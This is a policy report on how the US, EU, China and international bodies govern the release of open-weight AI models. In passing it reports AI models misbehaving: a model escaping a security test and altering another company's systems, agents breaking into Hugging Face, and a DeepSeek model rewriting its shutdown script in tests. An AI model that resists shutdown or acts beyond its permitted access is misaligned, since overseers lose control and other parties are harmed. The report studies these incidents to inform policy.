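On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards. The standards include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorised access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The title of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) suggests that the companies did not take on a legal duty.

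### The exemption for open models

The administration finished the framework for its voluntary review in early August but did not publish it. Much of what the public knows comes from unnamed sources. Three of them told Politico that the review would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last point matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

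The exemption likely had several causes. Open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, and the White House feared that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. It had also opposed restrictions on open models for some time. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came out against export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

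Industry pressure probably helped too. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign defended open models in general after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign went too far because it also persuaded the government to exempt open models from safety reviews.

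Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a ban on open models but wants the government to review them like any others. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it reached the internet because of an outside testing company's mistake, then altered another company's internal systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in dropping a safety check because a company plans to publish its model's weights.

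Opponents say reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. This is true, but the provider of a closed model can cancel a customer's access. A better answer is that reviewers can test a version of the open model that has been trained not to refuse harmful requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

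MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since copies spread around the world within minutes. He answers that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them through large cloud companies, and US law can reach both. Such a ban, like identity checks by hosting companies, would work best for the largest models. It would not reach foreign hosting companies, so MacCarthy wants an agreement with China.

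The timing of a review matters because a bad result can still change the decision to release a model if it comes before publication. An American company such as Meta could submit a model at that stage. If a Chinese company publishes a model before American reviewers see it, they can only assess it after people have already downloaded it.

The argument from capability has also weakened since August. By November, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to keep from all foreigners.

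### Where export controls can reach open weights

The United States first wrote export controls for model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations and excluded open-weight models of any size, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. A company would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to certain countries, but not to publish the same weights online. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its name from this result. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and does not enforce it.

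Nobody can contain a file once it is public, so the exclusion has a practical basis even though it looks perverse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The table applies that idea to each stage of a model's life.

| Stage | What a government could restrict | Main limit |
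|---|---|---|
| Training | Exports of advanced chips | Developers can use chips they already own or rent others abroad |
| Finished but unpublished weights | Sending the file abroad | The developer may be in another country |
| Published weights | Downloads from platforms under its laws | Copies remain everywhere else |
| Running the model | Hosting by cloud companies under its laws | Foreign hosts, and models small enough for a private machine |

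Controls are strongest before publication, in the first two rows. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods, which is a reason to concentrate on chips.

American controls on unpublished weights would bind only American developers, and most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In June, the month of the directive, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, then probably the strongest open-weight model. An essay in Lawfare criticises the belief that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

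A rule requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional problem, because American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop speech in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should still protect free speech. That would be prudent, since courts could strike down a system without such protection at the first challenge.

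### Bills in Congress

A statute could settle some of these doubts. The table lists the main federal proposals and two state laws.

| Proposal or law | What it applies to | What the government could do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Demand proof of precautions, block a release | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act, House | Risky AI models | Shut down or restrict a model | Unveiled in July |
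| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of export-controlled items | Require a licence | Pending in June |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Frontier models | Set rules for transparency, assessment and security testing | Discussion draft in July |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Fine developers up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
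| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Fine developers up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The Senate draft would do the most to change release decisions. Its negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. They had not published the text by mid-September, when Stan (2026) described its terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

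Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that AI companies had taken reasonable precautions. This would give Commerce clear authority for some of what it attempted in June and give companies a way to appeal. Such a duty of care could also be stricter for open-weight models without mentioning them, because precautions that are reasonable when a developer can switch a model off may be inadequate when it cannot recall the model. But if the bill covers only the most advanced models, an open model several months behind might fall outside it.

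The senators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. They were reportedly close to a deal when Anthropic's objections put it on hold. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, relaying a Punchbowl report, Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose their systems' risks publicly and opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions (orders to stop).

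On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for a "lame duck", the period between the election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The House bill responded to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It would reportedly let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Anthropic showed in June that a developer can obey such an order for a hosted model, but nobody could fully carry one out for weights already public.

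The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, including open ones. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. These limits would address the secrecy of the June directive, but they would not make a restriction on published weights easier to enforce.

### What California and New York require

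The two state laws rely on disclosure and do not let officials block a release. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights from theft.

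Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the larger ones must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, so the law does more to improve the public record than to limit what companies may release.

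SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so an American company that publishes a frontier model's weights has to publish a report with them. But the revenue test favours some open developers, because a start-up that gives away a powerful model may earn too little to face the heavier duties, even though its model is harder to control than a hosted one.

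New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, though published accounts do not specify which duties it would remove. While the talks are stalled, SB 53 remains one of the few binding American rules on what frontier developers disclose.

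### Who wants what

Nvidia campaigned to protect open models and gains directly from their spread, because companies that run them on their own machines need chips, which Nvidia sells. If everyone used a few closed services instead, Nvidia would depend more on a handful of very large customers, some of which design their own chips. Start-ups want open models because they can adapt them cheaply. Meta and Reflection AI publish weights and would bear the cost of any new review.

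Software companies have a similar interest. In December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and cited lower AI costs among the benefits, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. Its members build AI into the products they sell, so a cheaper model can raise their profits. Hospitals and universities can also save money by using cheaper models, so the benefit extends beyond the alliance's members. However, lower costs do not show whether a particular model is safe to publish.

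Anthropic's position in the Senate talks also fits its circumstances. It already publishes Risk Reports, so a disclosure rule would require less change from it than from a more secretive rival. A Commerce directive had also just cut it off from its customers for 18 days, so it had good reason to fear a permanent power of that kind. Public disclosure would be useful to outsiders whatever Anthropic's motive, but an injunction may be the only thing that stops a company determined to release a dangerous model.

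National-security critics of Chinese open models worry about dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese developers' strategy to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The developers give away the weights, sell products and services around them, and keep the customers who come to rely on them. American developers of closed models would gain if the US government restricted these competitors, which gives them a commercial reason to repeat the warning but does not make it wrong.

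Others share the concern about China but draw the opposite conclusion about American open models. Just Security published an argument that shutting down American open-model development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority. A good American model could win over a foreign university or start-up that would otherwise choose a Chinese one. It would do little about criminals, who can pick whichever open model is most useful to them, so the case for supporting American models rests more on influence and trade than on preventing misuse.

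## The European Union, China and international bodies

An American company that puts a model's weights online usually makes them available in Europe too, where it must follow the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has set rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, even if it has no office there, and the European Commission (the EU's executive) treats uploading weights to a public platform as offering the model. China's government has more power over its developers but has not said when it would use that power to stop a release, while international bodies can only advise.

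### Which duties open models escape

The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the guidance that accompanies the Act likewise exempted open models from its transparency rules but applied its copyright rules to all providers.

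This exemption makes sense if people can learn from a published model most of what they would learn from its documentation. Islam and Zaman found that they often can't. The Commission's guidelines narrow the exemption. A developer loses it by charging for the model, limiting its use to research, or requiring companies with many users to get a separate licence.

Developers also lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means it is among the most capable and could cause serious harm on a large scale. They must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models that a company plans to release openly, because the necessary measures may be harder to carry out after release.

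The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computational operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A common approximation is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process each token. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, six times the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold.

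Many large open models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Training a hypothetical model with 700 billion parameters, of which only 40 billion are active, on 28 trillion tokens would take about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model because of its abilities or number of users, but the weights might be public by then. The presumption is easy to apply, but it could miss an efficient model that is good at breaking into computers.

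### What the Code of Practice asks

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused at the time. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show another way of meeting them.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that, before release, developers must write a safety framework setting out what triggers an evaluation, how they will reduce risks and who is responsible. They should update it after incidents or significant changes to the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers free sample text, based mainly on this chapter, which small developers can use as a starting point.

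Under the Code, evaluators must seriously try to bring out the model's abilities, using techniques such as fine-tuning, and match the effort a realistic attacker could make. For an open model, this amounts to a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Few open-weight developers have published such tests, so most would have to do considerably more than they do now to meet the Code's standard.

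The Code requires developers to protect a model's weights against outside thieves and insiders until they publish or securely delete them. It exempts models less capable than one already available to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days if its model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death and 15 for serious damage to someone's health. These deadlines suit a company that can see how people use its model, but an open developer may first learn of an incident from public sources, so the Code suggests monitoring news reports, research papers and social media.

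### When a company fine-tunes a large open model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model legally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Suppose a medical software company downloads the 500-billion-parameter model from the first example and fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of clinical text. By the same formula, this takes 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. That is far below 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a third of the operations used in the original training, so the company does not become the model's provider. If the original developer never published its training figures, the company can use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and its fine-tuning is still far below that.

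The company may have duties for the product it sells, because the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, including some medical ones. Those rules are not in force yet. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

A richer company that retrained the model with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cross the threshold and have to notify the Commission, evaluate its version and meet the other systemic-risk duties.

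The one-third rule spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork meant for frontier developers. But the rule is based on training compute, and some of the most dangerous modifications need very little. Someone who fine-tuned the 500-billion-parameter model to remove its refusals and then reposted it would not become its provider under the guidelines. The Act therefore relies on the original developer to anticipate such changes before release.

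### How the Commission can enforce the rules

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

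Nobody needs the Commission's approval to publish weights, so it can intervene before a release only if it learns of a problem in time. The notification duty gives it a chance to learn of one for models above the compute threshold. After a release, an order to withdraw the weights would require the developer to take down its own copies and give platforms a reason to remove others, but it would not remove the copies people already have.

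### China wants both development and security

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for open source and sharing. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was to "ensure security and controllability", and that he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Some observers nonetheless concluded that China had committed itself to open-weight models whatever the risk.

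Chinese policy has paired development with security since at least 2014, when Xi Jinping called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's main regulation on generative AI also requires equal emphasis on the two. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, concludes that the government accepts that development and security can conflict but has not decided how to balance them for open weights.

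The most detailed official guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published on 14 September. TC260 lists weaknesses of both closed and open models. Developers of closed models set their own safety rules, and outsiders have trouble auditing them. With open models, people can remove or weaken the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. The previous version, from September 2025, had already responded to the worldwide spread of open models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

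Version 3.0 also identifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models, according to a television interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In the interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says the framework is guidance that does not bind companies, although regulators can use it as a yardstick. A government researcher quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

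The framework by itself therefore cannot stop a release. China's regulators do enforce binding rules on AI services. Mills reports that in 2026 they penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly. Such rules are much easier to apply to an app with a known operator than to a file on an unknown person's computer.

### Will China restrict its best models?

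Policy analysts warned in July that China might soon change its approach because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with the frontier, according to Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026). The government was also reportedly considering export controls on leading models, with tighter limits on overseas use for more capable ones. AInauten's *China May Lock Down Open-Source AI Models* repeats this claim but calls it thinly sourced and partly speculative.

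In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China's emerging policy to keep basic models free, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive models in China. They also think China supports open weights partly because it is short of computing power, and open models give Chinese chipmakers something to design for.

Webster agrees that China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or other means, and infers that officials found the risk of earlier releases acceptable. He lists several benefits the government would give up by stopping publication. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, help start-ups attract investment and staff, and undercut expensive American services. They also let companies that lack chips reach users without running every request themselves.

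He doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because it already monitors the platforms people would need to organise on. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model might change it, as might proof that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But officials could respond by requiring safer training data or better refusals and still allow publication. They may also think they have time, because if Chinese models are about six months behind, American companies should run into new dangers first.

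Webster wrote this in August and asked whether China would tolerate an open model as capable as Mythos. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since come close to that level, and their developers published the weights. Officials may have reviewed the models privately, so the releases do not disprove Cheung and Wang's account, but they do suggest that any limit on capability is higher than many people expected. China could still lower it, since Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, saw no guarantee that state support for open weights would continue.

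Companies can also close their models for their own reasons. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster attributes this mainly to Alibaba's interest in selling cloud services. The company went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that makes releasing a model's weights a separate decision from hosting the model. A model that passes the review for DeepSeek's online service does not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

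DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three tiers:

- L1 models are less risky than the strongest open model, and DeepSeek may publish them.
- L2 models match or exceed it but remain below the closed frontier, and must meet extra conditions.
- L3 models need a documented safety margin below the company's red lines, or DeepSeek will not publish the weights.

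An internal ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, so DeepSeek is another company that assesses itself.

Good evidence supported separating the two decisions. A week earlier, Concordia AI had reported tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. It did so 12% of the time with the provider's filters and 40% of the time without them, which is the relevant figure for open weights.

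The lowest tier has the usual weakness of a marginal-risk test, which is that a model's rating depends on what others have already released. The release of an American model could move DeepSeek's next model from L2 to L1 without making DeepSeek's model any safer.

### What international bodies recommend

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. It also found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse.

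The report recommends strengthening critical infrastructure, building tools to detect AI-generated content and preparing institutions for new threats. Any government with enough money can begin strengthening infrastructure and preparing institutions without another country's permission. Better-protected hospitals are harder to attack, whether the attacker uses an American model or a Chinese one. Detecting AI-generated content is more difficult because people can remove an open model's watermarks.

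According to Tse and colleagues, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its preliminary report of July 2026 that developers can no longer see how people use a model once its weights are public. The panel also said that shared, standardised risk thresholds are urgently needed. It can assess evidence but cannot impose a threshold. Developers could adopt common thresholds and governments could write them into law, but they would first have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and even the leading companies have not done so.

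UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) on 17 November. It examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread among terrorists, criminals and other groups outside governments, and why policy has not kept up. A related UNIDIR project, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, notes that the spread of drones and of language models depends on different things, so one set of controls may not suit both. Customs officers can seize a shipment of drones, but controlling model weights would mean targeting the chips or the hosting companies.

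The OECD's guide *AI openness* prescribes no single policy. It notes that the marginal risk of a release can differ from country to country, which makes common rules harder to agree on. A model that finds flaws in old hospital software adds little danger where hospitals have updated their systems and much more where they haven't. Two governments could therefore assess the same release honestly and reach different conclusions.

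### Who could stop a dangerous release

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that would give ordinary criminals a serious new ability to attack hospitals. The table compares what the authorities could do about a release at home and about one abroad.

| Authority | Before a developer at home publishes | After a developer abroad publishes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ask or pressure the company; no agency has clear legal power to forbid publication | Sanction the developer, or act against American platforms and hosts |
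| European Union | Investigate, and require changes if the Commission learns of a systemic risk in time | Fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model from the EU |
| China | Forbid publication, by law or by private instruction | Block downloads and stop Chinese companies from hosting the model |

China's government probably has the strongest control over its own developers, though outsiders might never learn that it had used that control. The European Commission has the clearest published powers, but few of the leading open-weight developers are European. In the United States, the voluntary federal review reportedly exempts open models, and officials would rely on pressure or on an untested reading of export law.

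The measures in the right-hand column are weaker in every row because they all begin after copies exist. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, which Sharma notes anyone could download. Between those dates, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to American goods, would be "on the table", according to Lawfare. He was responding to alleged distillation rather than to the danger of open weights, but the same tools would be available for both. They could make Moonshot's next model harder to train, but they could not take back the K3 weights.

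A fine has less effect on a company that earns nothing in Europe. Such a company might ignore the Commission or use a licence that excludes Europeans. A criminal in Europe could download the model anyway, while a European hospital that respects the licence would have to find another model for its own defence. National rules therefore matter most in the few countries whose developers could be first to publish weights at a new level of capability.

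A permissive country's releases also affect closed models elsewhere. *AI openness* warns that publishing one model's weights can expose weaknesses in others and make them easier to trick. An attacker can develop an attack on an open model, where no host is monitoring its use, and then try it on a closed one. Companies in a cautious country may also cite foreign models as a reason to publish their own.

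An agreement to delay the most dangerous releases could start without every country, because few can train a frontier model. But the United States and China would both have to join, and each would have to trust the other's tests. Sharing warnings may be easier. If American companies encounter new dangers first, as Webster's Chinese contacts expect, the companies could tell Chinese officials what to test for before a Chinese developer publishes a similar model. But a useful warning would have to describe the dangerous ability in some detail, and the American government would be giving that description to a country it accuses of hacking.
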